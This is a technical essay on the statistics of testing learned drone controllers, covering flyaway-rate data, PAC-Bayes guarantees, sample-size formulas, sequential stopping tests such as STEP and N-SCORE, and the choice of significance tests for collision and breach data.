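The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. EASA requires the applicant to freeze the configuration before testing and warns that later changes may invalidate hours already flown. With conventional code, an engineer can sometimes show that changing one function does not affect the others. Retraining a network can alter any of its weights, and nobody can tell from the new weights which manoeuvres will change, so the hours already flown were flown by a different controller. A company that retrained its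 network every week would have to fly 18 drones day and night to finish a 3,000-hour test between versions.

Even with frozen software, flight hours are an awkward measure of safety. Code fails when it receives an input it handles badly, not from wear as a motor does, and a thousand hours over the same field may contain few new inputs. The CAA warns that operating time alone doesn't allow an accurate analysis of some software-based systems. It recommends methods such as model checking and development assurance, but these are hard to apply to a large network.

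### One flyaway in 1.4 million hours

Drone operators have reported far more flight hours than these tests require. *Probability of a UAS Flyaway* (Franken, Metz and Zuidhof, 2025), a white paper from the Dutch operators' association DCRO, compiles figures from 37 members and four large foreign operators. Together, the operators reported one flyaway in an estimated 1,411,183 flight hours.

The white paper gives the rate as about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but one event in 1,411,183 hours is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, half as much. With only one event, the exact 95% interval runs from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a factor of more than 200, and that uncertainty matters more than the arithmetic error.

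SORA 2.5 assumes far higher rates than the Dutch estimate. Franken and colleagues explain that it assumes a drone with low-robustness containment leaves its operational volume once in 1,000 hours, and that the system for ending the flight fails in one of ten such cases, which gives one flyaway in 10,000 hours. Even the top of the Dutch interval is 25 times lower, although it includes flights that end just outside the operational volume, while the SORA figure covers only drones that keep flying.

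DJI, which makes most of the drones these operators use, separately supplied rates of exit from the operational volume, ranging from 0.7 to 3.2 per 100,000 hours depending on the model. The white paper assumes that one exit in ten becomes a flyaway and concludes that the two sources agree closely. With the correct Dutch rate, DJI's average implies about two and a half times as many flyaways as the operators reported, but the difference is within the statistical uncertainty.

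The operators conclude that regulators demand too much. A flight termination system, which cuts the motors or opens a parachute on command, can malfunction and bring down a working drone. The operators argue that this is more likely than a flyaway, though they give no failure rate for such systems. They want regulators to stop considering the ground risk outside the buffer for professional operators, and to make uniform safety reporting compulsory. In 2016, the Dutch authorities reduced the minimum distance from major highways from 150 m to 25 m because of the operators' statistics.

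These data have obvious weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, and operators and manufacturers benefit from a low figure. The operators counted flights instead of hours, so the white paper estimated hours by assuming that each flight lasted 20 minutes. The data combine many drone models, and some flights may appear in both the operators' and DJI's figures. One of DJI's rates is based on 5.4 million flight hours in the table but 5.4 million flights in the discussion.

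None of this easily explains why the operators' flyaway rate is so far below the one SORA assumes. The operators would have to have concealed about 140 flyaways for the true rate to be one in 10,000 hours. Even if their flights lasted only five minutes on average, the rate would be below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The operators are probably right that, for professional crews flying established drones, flyaways are much rarer than SORA assumes.

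However, these data don't show that a learned controller is safe, because they describe mostly mass-produced drones with conventional autopilots, flown by trained pilots. DCRO's members had numerous losses of control between 2011 and 2023 but no flyaways, which Franken and colleagues attribute to the pilots' training. A pilot may find it harder to rescue a drone whose network is steering it in the wrong direction, particularly at high speed or out of sight. If every drone in a fleet runs the same network, they also share its weaknesses.

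Regulators are cautious about much smaller steps. EASA doesn't let operators in its medium-risk "specific" category automatically take credit for the record of drones in the low-risk "open" category. The Dutch figures can still support claims about parts that stay the same, such as motors and radio links. But using the whole record as a Bayesian prior for a new network would largely determine the estimate before the network had flown, since 3,000 hours of testing would barely change a prior based on 1.4 million hours.

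### A guarantee from simulated courses

If real flight hours are too expensive, a team can try to guarantee a success rate from simulation. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar at Princeton made an early attempt with a drone, adding flights to the 2020 journal version of their 2018 paper, *PAC-Bayes Control*. They trained a policy on 1,000 simulated obstacle courses and calculated its guaranteed success rate from the same courses.

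Normally this would be cheating, because a policy can memorise its training courses. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") adds a penalty for how closely the training has fitted the policy to them. The team first spreads its bets over a set of candidate policies, in a distribution P₀ that it chooses before looking at the courses. Training shifts the bets to a new distribution P, and for each flight the drone draws a policy from P. With probability 1 − δ, the average failure rate on new courses is at most

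C + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

Here C is the failure rate on the N training courses, and KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the bets have moved.

The drone had 100 candidates, each a simple rule for turning away from nearby obstacles. None was a neural network. With 1,000 courses and 99% confidence, the penalty in this formula is 6.6 percentage points if the bets stay evenly spread and 8.2 points if they all move to one rule. Majumdar and colleagues used a tighter version for their final figure, a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. (Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots' performance in unknown territory* gives 88.4%.)

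They then flew a 75 g Parrot Swing, a cross between a quadrotor and a small plane, among cylinders in a netted area at 2 m/s. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the obstacles and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This fits the guarantee but barely tests it, because a drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least as well in about 9% of 20-flight trials.

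The guarantee covers simulated courses drawn in the same way as the training courses. It is an average across courses, so the drone may fail every time on a particular one. Majumdar and colleagues extended the guarantee to courses that differ from the training courses by no more than a known amount. They tested this version on a simulated wheeled robot, with obstacles whose average radius was 11 cm larger than in training. With 5,000 training courses, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the robot succeeded in about 92% of cases. Nobody knows how much a real forest differs from a simulator by the same measure.

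Testing the finished policy on new courses often gives as good a limit on the failure rate as a PAC-Bayes guarantee. In another test with the wheeled robot, 1,000 training courses gave a guaranteed failure rate of at most 12.1%, and a check on 100,000 further courses found a rate of 8.8%. If the team had tested the finished policy on 1,000 new courses and seen 88 failures, the exact 99% upper limit would have been about 11%. When a simulator can easily produce new courses, a fresh test is the better choice, and it works for any network. The PAC-Bayes guarantee is more useful when courses are scarce, for instance because each one is a scan of a real place.

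Majumdar and colleagues also used the method to train a neural network for a simulated robot arm, with a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% at grasping new objects. Later papers applied it to neural networks for drones. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020), a network chose among 25 short manoeuvres for a simulated quadrotor and, with 4,000 training courses, had a guaranteed success rate of 78.45%. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) combined real data with artificially generated courses. With 4,480 courses, it guaranteed that the average cost of a flight, its measure of failure, would be at most 0.1676. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) used the Parrot Swing again, this time with a monitor that predicts when the policy is about to fail, and guaranteed limits on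 missed failures and false alarms.

Standard reinforcement learning also learns from successive moments of the same flight, which are not independent. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the basic PAC-Bayes inequality requires independent data. Majumdar and colleagues met this requirement by treating each whole course as one data point. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) derived a bound that allows for this dependence, but they tested it on standard control tasks, not drones.

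The guaranteed rates are still low for everyday use. Majumdar told Princeton that for a drone in a real environment, even a 95% success rate "probably isn't good enough". At that rate, a drone making ten flights a day would fail once every two days on average.

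## How many trials does a comparison need, and may testing stop early?

Comparing two controllers takes more flights than setting a limit on one controller's failure rate, because chance affects both results. To tell a controller that collides in 10% of flights from one that collides in 5%, a team needs about 435 flights with each. Most drone studies fly 5 to 50, which is enough to reveal only very large differences. A team can save flights by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but it needs a test designed for that, because an ordinary test produces too many false positives if the team checks the results repeatedly.

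### The sample-size formula

Let p₁ be the baseline's true collision rate, p₂ the new controller's, and p̄ the average of the two. The number of independent flights needed with each controller is

n = (z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)².

- **z_α** sets the false-positive rate. It is 1.96 for a 5% rate in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction.
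- **z_β** sets the power. It is 0.84 for 80% power, which means missing one real difference in five.
- **The two square roots** describe how much chance scatters the difference between the observed rates. The first applies if the controllers are equally safe and the second if their rates are p₁ and p₂.
- **p₁ − p₂** is the gap the team wants to detect. Because the formula squares it, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of flights.

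For rates of 20% and 5%, p̄ is 12.5% and the square roots are 0.468 and 0.456. The top of the fraction is (1.96 × 0.468 + 0.84 × 0.456)², or about 1.69. Dividing by 0.15² gives 75.1, so the team needs 76 flights with each controller.

| Baseline's collision rate | New controller's collision rate | Flights per controller | Expected collisions, baseline and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 76 | 15 and 4 |
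| 10% | 5% | 435 | 44 and 22 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,320 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

These numbers are minimums. Raising the power to 90% increases the 435 flights to 582. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative than the test the formula assumes, needs about 88 flights instead of 76 in the first row and 474 instead of 435 in the second. Repeating flights over the same obstacle layouts also increases the number needed.

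The team has to choose p₁ and p₂ before it has any results. The baseline's rate, p₁, can come from earlier flights, and p₂ should be the highest rate that would still make the new controller worth adopting. Taking p₂ from a few promising first flights usually makes the planned test too small.

### Why rarer collisions cost more

In each of the last three rows of the table, the controller halves the collision rate and the test needs roughly 70 collisions in total. Flights without a collision add little information, so the rarer collisions are, the more flights it takes to collect those 70. At low rates, detecting a halving takes about 47/p₁ flights per controller.

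In the formula, when both rates fall to a tenth, the gap between them also falls to a tenth. The scatter falls only to about a third, because it depends on the square root of the rates. The comparison therefore needs ten times as many flights to make up the difference.

Comparing collision rates of 10% and 5% on real drones takes 870 flights, about 65 of which would end in a collision. At five minutes per flight, including the reset, the campaign would last nine working days, not counting repairs. Simulation makes this many flights practical. Azad and colleagues found simulated collision rates of 8.2% and 2.9%, a gap that about 290 independent flights per controller would usually be enough to detect, and they flew 2,304.

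### What small studies can detect

Suppose the new controller flies without a collision. The next table shows how many collisions the baseline must have in the same number of flights for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test.

| Flights per controller | Baseline collisions needed | Baseline's observed rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.03 |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.047 |
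| 50 | 6 | 12% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 6 | 6% | 0.03 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the controllers were equally safe. If each controller flies ten times and one has no collisions while the other has four, the p-value is about 0.09, so even a 40-percentage-point difference could plausibly be due to chance.

A real improvement rarely produces such a lopsided result. If the true rates are 20% and 5%, ten flights with each controller give a power of 2%, and twenty give 17%. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore almost no evidence that the controllers are equally safe.

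The rare significant result from a small study also exaggerates the difference between controllers. With ten flights per controller, a difference must be at least 50 percentage points to reach significance, so if the true difference is 15 points, every significant result will overstate it more than threefold. Papers that report only their significant comparisons will make new controllers look far better than they are.

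### What researchers fly in practice

Zhang, Lei and colleagues made ten real flights for each combination of course and speed, and Lee and colleagues made 20 in total. Even in simulation, Li and colleagues ran only ten trials for each combination of algorithm, scene and drone model. Each of their averages over 36 drone models covers 360 trials, enough to detect a gap of about 10 percentage points if the trials are independent. But a reader choosing an algorithm for one drone model in one scene can compare only ten trials of each.

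Li and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the averages by bootstrapping, or resampling the recorded results, 1,000 times. A bootstrap interval, like the textbook interval, has zero width when every trial ends the same way. This happened in several scenes with the baseline that flew straight ahead.

Tests of robot hands and arms use samples as small as those in drone tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 did not report the number of trials. Among the 39 papers with a clear number of trials per condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of hardware trials in robotics at 20 to 30.

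In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested robot-arm policies trained on hundreds of tasks. They made 50 hardware runs and, with a few exceptions, 200 simulated runs for each combination of task, policy and condition. The people running the hardware tests did not know which policy was in control.

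When success rates are around 50%, a comparison with 50 runs per policy has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 28 percentage points. With 200 runs per policy, it has the same chance of detecting a gap of 14 points. If the safer controller collides in 5% of flights, 50 flights per controller would usually be enough to detect the difference from a baseline that collides in 25%, and 200 would usually be enough if the baseline collides in 13%. Barreiros and colleagues note that 50 runs generally leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide.

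Barreiros and colleagues compared policies trained from scratch on a single task with policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on that one. In normal simulated conditions, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better in only 3 of 16 familiar tasks, but the improvement was clear when they combined the tasks. They warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, and the sample sizes in Abuelsamen's survey support that warning.

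Scoring errors also limit how small a difference a comparison can detect. When a second group of people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 hardware runs, they disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases. An error rate of that size hardly affects a comparison of 50% with 80%, but if the collision rates are 2% and 1%, it could produce more false collisions than real ones. Measuring rare collisions therefore calls for automatic scoring as well as more flights.

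Flying both controllers through the same scenarios reduces the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs can detect a 20-point difference in success rate, assuming that the two outcomes differ in 30% of the pairs. Without matching, detecting that difference would take 97 trials per controller at success rates of 40% and 60%. The reduction depends on the 30% figure, which Abuelsamen had to assume because the surveyed papers don't report it.

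### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

A team that sees 0 collisions with one controller and 4 with another after ten flights each, with a p-value of 0.09, will be tempted to fly a few more. If the new flights push the p-value below 0.05, the team stops and announces a result, and if they don't, it keeps flying.

An ordinary 5% test limits false positives to 5% only if the team fixes the number of flights in advance and tests once. Every extra check gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant difference, and the team stops at the first one. With two equally spaced checks, the false-positive rate is about 8%. With five it is about 14%, and with ten about 19%. (Five separate experiments would give 23%, but here each check reuses the earlier flights.)

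The false positive rate keeps rising with more checks. In a simulated school study in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 checks produced false positives 37.6% of the time. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a researcher who can continue indefinitely is certain to find a significant difference eventually, even when no real difference exists.

Repeatedly checking whether to stop early can inflate the false-positive rate of a Bayesian analysis too. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) shows that a Bayesian clinical trial with an uninformative prior has the same inflated rate as a frequentist one. A prior concentrated on "no difference" lowers the rate, but it also reduces the trial's power to detect a real difference.

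Medical researchers have long used stricter thresholds for planned checks, as *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes. For five checks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 each time. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with an extremely strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.04 by the last check, so it loses little power if the trial runs to the end. Alpha spending divides the permitted 5% chance of a false positive over the course of the trial and allows a flexible schedule of checks. These methods usually assume that the results follow a bell curve, which is unrealistic when there are only three collisions.

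Another reason drone teams need flexibility is that a crash can destroy their only prototype. If the team then stops and analyzes the data with an ordinary statistical test, the results have determined the sample size, even though nobody meant to influence the outcome.

### STEP: a table of stopping points

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, confirmed by simulation that Barnard's test, a powerful test for comparing two success rates, exceeds its error limit when researchers repeat it as results arrive. They then designed a sequential test called STEP for small samples of yes-or-no outcomes. For drones, a success could be a flight that reaches the goal without a collision. The test works as follows:

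1. **Set the limits.** Before the first trial, the team chooses the permitted false-positive rate, such as 5%, and the maximum number of trials per controller, N.
2. **Record the state.** In each round, both controllers make one trial. The state consists of three numbers, namely the baseline's successes, the new controller's successes and the number of rounds so far.
3. **Look up the decision.** For every round, a table divides the possible states into three regions. In one the team stops and concludes that the new controller is better, in another it stops and concludes that the baseline is better, and in the third it continues. On the border between regions, a random draw may decide.
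4. **Stop at N.** If the state is still in the "continue" region after N rounds, the team reports that it could not reach a decision.

STEP calculates the table before testing begins. It spreads the permitted chance of a false positive evenly over the N rounds, so with a 5% limit and a maximum of 50 rounds, the cumulative limit rises by 0.1 percentage points each round. For each of many possible success rates, the program assumes that both controllers share that rate and calculates the probability of every state. It then makes the stopping regions as large as it can while keeping the chance of having stopped wrongly by each round within that round's cumulative limit.

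Suppose the new controller succeeds in the first round and the baseline fails. If both controllers succeed half the time, this result has a probability of 25%, far more than the budget allows. The probability that the new controller succeeds in all of the first five rounds while the baseline fails in all of them is just under 0.1%. This is about the budget for a single round, so such a result can justify stopping.

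Snyder and colleagues compared an early version of a towel-folding policy with a later one from the same training run. The early version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92% of 50. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each with the maximum, N, set at 50, and after 23 with N set at 500, so the larger maximum would have added only four trials per version.

STEP reached no decision in one comparison where the difference was small. A policy placed a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials when most scenes had no extra objects, and in 59% when extra objects were more common. Snyder and colleagues estimate that, if those were the true rates, a reliable decision would require allowing up to about 500 trials per condition.

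The closest example to a comparison of rare collisions is a simulated block-stacking task in which one policy never succeeded in 500 trials and the other succeeded in 3%. With a false-positive limit of 1%, STEP needed 225 trials of each policy, enough for about seven successes by the better one on average. The next-best sequential test needed 329. This 32% saving is the largest in the paper, but it is measured against other sequential tests, not a fixed number of trials.

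### N-SCORE: evidence that multiplies

STEP handles only yes-or-no outcomes. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which also accepts any score between 0 and 1. After each pair of trials, with a score of r₀ for the baseline and r₁ for the new controller, the evidence is multiplied by

1 + k(r₁ − r₀).

The evidence starts at 1, and the evaluator must choose k, a number between 0 and 1, before flying the pair. The evaluator stops testing and concludes that the new controller is better when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-positive rate. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

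Suppose k is 0.5 and a flight scores 1 if it has no collision and 0 if it has one. A pair in which only the baseline collides is a win for the new controller and multiplies the evidence by 1.5. A pair in which only the new controller collides is a loss and halves the evidence. If both collide or neither does, the evidence stays the same. Eight wins and no losses give 1.5⁸ = 25.6, which is enough, but seven wins give only 17.1. The new controller needs ten wins if it has one loss, and thirteen if it has three.

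The guarantee comes from gambling theory. The evidence rises and falls like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the new controller in every pair. If the new controller is no better than the baseline, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching twenty dollars is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the team checks the results and whenever it stops, so ending the test early because a prototype breaks doesn't invalidate the result.

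A larger bet can reach the threshold sooner, but each loss reduces the evidence more. With k = 1, five straight wins are enough, but a single loss permanently reduces the evidence to zero. N-SCORE therefore adjusts k after each pair, using the results so far.

The calculation above tests only whether the new controller is better. Testing whether it is worse requires a second test with the roles reversed. To keep the total false-positive rate at 5%, as in the earlier two-sided tests, each test needs a threshold of 40, which takes ten straight wins to reach with k = 0.5.

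(One formula in the paper describes the 5% as the chance that a declared improvement is false. The method actually limits the chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. The share of declared improvements that are false also depends on how often new controllers really are better.)

### What graded scores add

Snyder and colleagues applied several tests to five simulated and five hardware tasks from the Toyota data. The next table shows the total number of trials for both policies. Tasks without a decision count at their full number of trials.

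| | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

Partial credit is a score for how many steps of a task the robot completed. With such scores, N-SCORE needed 70% fewer trials than the fixed number in simulation and 43% fewer on hardware. In simulation, it also needed less than half as many trials as STEP did with yes-or-no outcomes. In one hardware task, cutting an apple, none of the yes-or-no tests reached a decision within 50 trials per policy, while testing with partial credit reached one after 29.

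Most of this saving comes from the partial-credit scores, not the new test. WSR, an older sequential method, did about as well when it used the same scores. For yes-or-no outcomes, STEP was faster than N-SCORE.

A drone team could use clearance as a graded score, such as 0 for 0 m and 1 for 1 m or more. But N-SCORE would compare average scores, and a higher average doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. Suppose the baseline always keeps a clearance of half a metre, while the new controller keeps a full metre in nine flights out of ten and collides in the tenth. Their average scores are 0.5 and 0.9. With k = 0.5, N-SCORE would typically declare the new controller better after about 17 pairs, even though only the new controller collides. A team that cares about collisions can use graded scores to choose which controllers to test further, but should base its safety claim on collisions.

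### Comparing more than two controllers

Four controllers form six pairs, and if each pair is tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false positive can exceed 5%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by six. With N-SCORE, this raises the threshold from 20 to 120, and the number of straight wins needed to reach it at k = 0.5 from eight to twelve.

Badithela and colleagues reduce the number of trials needed with AnyRank, which combines N-SCORE with a shared error budget. When the test settles one pair, that pair's share of the budget passes to the undecided pairs, and further trials go to the controllers in those pairs. Researchers can use a simulator to predict which pairs will be easiest to separate and give them a larger share at the start. If the predictions are wrong, the ranking takes longer, but the limit on errors still holds. AnyRank therefore suits drones,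 whose simulators are useful but imperfect. On robot-manipulation data, it needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier rigorous methods.

### When most pairs end in a tie

Snyder and colleagues tested STEP and N-SCORE on robot manipulation, and N-SCORE also on simulated control tasks such as walking, but they tested neither on drones. Failures were common in most of those tasks, so many pairs had different outcomes. With good drone controllers, neither controller collides in most pairs, and those pairs add no evidence.

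If the baseline collides in 10% of flights and the new controller in 5%, independently of each other, the new controller wins 9.5% of the pairs, loses 4.5% and ties the other 86%. Even with the best fixed value of k, N-SCORE would need roughly 330 pairs on average to reach a threshold of 20. At rates of 2% and 1%, 97% of pairs are ties and the average rises to roughly 1,700 pairs. An ordinary one-sided test with 80% power needs about 340 flights per controller in the first case and 1,830 in the second, so stopping early would save very little. The large savings on robot arms came from big differences and graded scores, both of which may be missing when comparing rare collisions.

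Flying both controllers through the same scenarios helps N-SCORE more than STEP. Suppose the collision rates are again 10% and 5%, but the new controller collides only in scenarios where the baseline also collides. The new controller then never loses a pair, and the eight wins take 160 pairs on average. STEP can't use this overlap because it keeps only each controller's total number of collisions. Both tests still need the pairs to be independent, which in practice means a new layout for each pair.

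Making the courses harder reduces the number of flights needed more than any choice of statistical test does. Barreiros and colleagues made their tasks difficult, aiming for success rates of around 50%, because differences between policies are easiest to detect there. A drone team could narrow the gaps or raise the speed until the baseline controller collides in 20% of flights. If the new controller then collides in 5%, 76 flights with each controller will usually be enough to detect the difference, compared with 2,320 on courses where the rates are 2% and 1%.

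The result would apply only to the harder courses, and the advantage may be much smaller on ordinary ones. Similarly, in Kunapuli and colleagues' ball-catching test, the best network's large lead almost vanished when the drone had more time.

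## Which significance test suits which data?

After the flights, the team has to decide whether the results show a real difference in safety or only chance. The right test depends on what the team measured and how it arranged the flights. With the wrong test, the team can miss a real improvement or mistake chance variation for an improvement.

| Data | Suitable test | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
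| Yes/no outcomes, separate flights | Barnard, Boschloo or Fisher | Collision rates |
| Yes/no outcomes, same scenarios for both controllers | McNemar | Scenarios in which only one controller collided |
| Breach counts | Conditional Poisson test, or permutation by flight | Breaches per hour |
| Clearance and other graded measures | Welch, rank or permutation test | Averages, typical flights or a chosen statistic |
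| Several flights per layout | Cluster bootstrap or mixed-effects logistic regression | Collision rates across layouts |
| Regression in which one controller never collided | Firth's correction | Odds of a collision |
| A claim that the new controller is no less safe | Non-inferiority test | The increase in collisions and an agreed margin |

These tests assume that the team fixed the number of flights in advance. Stopping early requires a sequential test.

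### Separate flights with yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose the new controller collides in 2 of 50 flights and the baseline in 7 of 50. Fisher's exact test takes the total of nine collisions as given. If the controllers are equally safe, chance alone decides how the nine collisions divide between them, as if someone had shuffled 100 cards, nine of them marked, and dealt two hands of 50. The probability that the new controller gets k of them is

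C(50, k) · C(50, 9 − k) / C(100, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The new controller would get two or fewer in 8.0% of deals. Doubling this to allow for a difference in the other direction gives p = 0.16, so the result isn't significant.

Fisher's test is conservative here because nine collisions can be split in only ten ways. The next more extreme split, 1 and 8, has a p-value of 0.03. The test therefore produces false positives only 3% of the time instead of the permitted 5%, which reduces its power.

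Drone teams choose the number of flights in advance, but not the number of collisions. *Fisher's exact test*, a manual page for the statistics library SciPy, describes a drug trial with the same design. It states that Fisher's test is conservative for this design and that Boschloo's test is more powerful.

Barnard's test treats only the number of flights by each controller as fixed. It ranks all 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible results by how strongly the two collision rates differ, then adds up the probabilities of those at least as extreme as the observed one. This sum depends on the collision rate the two controllers would share if they were equally safe. That rate is unknown, so the test calculates the sum for every possible rate and takes the largest as the p-value. Boschloo's test works the same way but ranks the results by their Fisher p-values, which guarantees that it is never less powerful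 than Fisher's test. Both tests allow many more possible results than Fisher's, so their false-positive rates can get closer to the permitted 5%.

For 2 collisions against 7, both tests give a p-value of about 0.1, still not significant. The choice matters more in very small studies. With no collisions in ten flights against four in ten, Fisher's p-value is 0.09, while Barnard's and Boschloo's are both 0.04. The team has to name its test before the first flight, because running all three and reporting the lowest p-value would produce extra false positives.

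A p-value doesn't show how large the difference is, so the report also needs an interval. Here the observed difference is d = 10 percentage points. One good method combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates, which are 1.1% to 13.5% for the new controller (l₁ to u₁) and 7.0% to 26.2% for the baseline (l₂ to u₂):

- lower limit = d − √((p̂₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p̂₁)²)
- upper limit = d + √((u₂ − p̂₂)² + (p̂₁ − l₁)²)

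The result runs from −2 to +23 points. The new controller could be slightly worse than the baseline or far safer.

A confidence interval and a p-value from different methods can contradict each other, with one excluding "no difference" and the other not. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) examines whether the two agree, along with power and coverage, and shows that no method has every desirable property. The simplest approach is to take both from one procedure, such as the function in R Documentation's *Boschloo's test for 2x2 Tables*, which can return a confidence interval with the test.

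### The same scenarios for both controllers

Suppose controllers A and B fly the same 100 simulated scenarios. Both collide in 6, only A in 1, only B in 9, and neither in the remaining 84.

McNemar's test uses only the ten scenarios in which the outcomes differ, called discordant pairs. If the controllers are equally safe, each discordant pair is like a coin toss. The probability of one head or fewer in ten tosses is 11/1,024, and doubling it gives p = 0.02.

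If an analyst ignored the pairing and compared 7 collisions in 100 flights with 15 in 100, Fisher's test would give p = 0.11. The six shared collisions probably came from scenarios that are hard for any controller. McNemar's test excludes them from the comparison, but Fisher's test counts them as random variation.

Significance at the 5% level requires at least six discordant pairs, because five pairs that all favour the same method give p = 0.06. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing* (Suhas, Salwan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the work among the motors when one motor is weak, using 30 matched trials of simulated emergency landings per condition. With a drone 10% lighter than normal, one method landed safely 30 times and the other 27, and the three discordant pairs give p = 0.25. With motors that produced 10% more thrust, the counts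 were 30 and 18, and the 12 discordant pairs give p = 0.0005.

Statisticians disagree about the exact McNemar test, which is conservative for the same reason as Fisher's. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and true rates. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's rate barely rose above 3%, even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the two-sided p-value. For 1 pair against 9, this lowers the p-value from 0.021 to 0.012, and for 1 against 7, as in one of their medical examples, from 0.070 to 0.039.

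The mid-p version's error rate is not mathematically guaranteed to stay within 5%, but it did in all 9,595 cases. *TRIAGE*, a review of statistics for evaluating medical AI models, notes that analysts often prefer the mid-p version in small samples. It is a sensible choice for research if the team chooses it in advance. The exact test is safer for a regulator who needs a guaranteed error rate.

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact test on a much larger sample. It compares two rules, neither of them learned, for how an Amazon delivery drone should dodge a crewed aircraft. The first steers directly away from where the aircraft is expected to pass. The second steers away from the geometric plane containing both directions of flight, because the drone's cameras judge direction much better than distance. In 10,000 simulated encounters, both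 rules led to a collision in 25, only the first did in 56, and only the second did in 9. The p-value is 0.000000002. Treating the totals of 81 and 34 collisions as unpaired would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

Even such a small p-value applies only to the conditions tested. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical space for manoeuvres, the ranking of the two rules reversed. The first rule then led to 8.8% of the collisions that flying straight on would have caused, and the second led to 12.7%.

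Gao and colleagues had ideal data for McNemar's test, because all their policies flew the same 1,560 scenes, but they reported no significance test. They trained ScanDreamer with a penalty for flying in directions its camera can't see, and a variant without that penalty. They then counted "off-axis" collisions, in which the drone was moving more than 30 degrees away from the camera's line of sight. Across three pairs of networks, there were 339 episodes in which only the variant had such a collision and 39 in which only ScanDreamer did. If the networks were equally safe, the probability of a split this uneven would be far below one in a billion.

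When a paper gives only totals, readers can still work out the least favourable case. ScanDreamer collided in an average of about 56 of the 1,560 scenes, and AirDreamer, with the same amount of training, in about 449. In the case least favourable to ScanDreamer, no scene caused both to collide, so the discordant counts would be 56 and 449, which is still overwhelming evidence that ScanDreamer collides less often. For smaller differences, the p-value depends heavily on the overlap, so papers should publish both discordant counts. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests AI agents on designing neutron instruments, reports both to show readers how few episodes a difference may rest on.

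### Breach counts

A flight can have several geofence breaches, so its outcome is a count. Suppose controller A has 3 breaches and controller B has 11, each in 12 flight hours. If breaches occur independently and at a constant rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

The conditional test takes the total of 14 breaches as given. With equal flight times and equal rates, each breach is equally likely to belong to A or B. The probability that A gets three or fewer is 470/16,384, or 2.9%, and doubling it gives p = 0.06. B's breach rate is 3.7 times A's, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to about 20. If the flight times T_A and T_B differ, A's expected share of the breaches under equal rates is T_A/(T_A + T_B).

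Now suppose each controller made 36 flights of 20 minutes, and 8 of B's 11 breaches came from one flight that wobbled along the fence. Only 4 of B's flights had a breach, compared with 3 of A's, so the apparent difference comes almost entirely from that one flight.

In the Poisson model, the variance of the counts equals their mean. B's breaches per flight have a mean of 0.31 and a variance of 1.8, about six times as large, so statisticians would call the data overdispersed. The breaches don't occur independently, and a test that assumes they do gives a p-value that is too low.

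A similar burst affects a comparison in *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which studies programs that search for traffic scenarios in which a simulated car crashes. A rival program, PAFOT, averaged more collisions per hour (about 179), although a smaller share of its scenarios ended in a collision (79% against 91%). A likely explanation is that, in some runs, PAFOT placed another vehicle right beside the car and caused a string of almost instant collisions.

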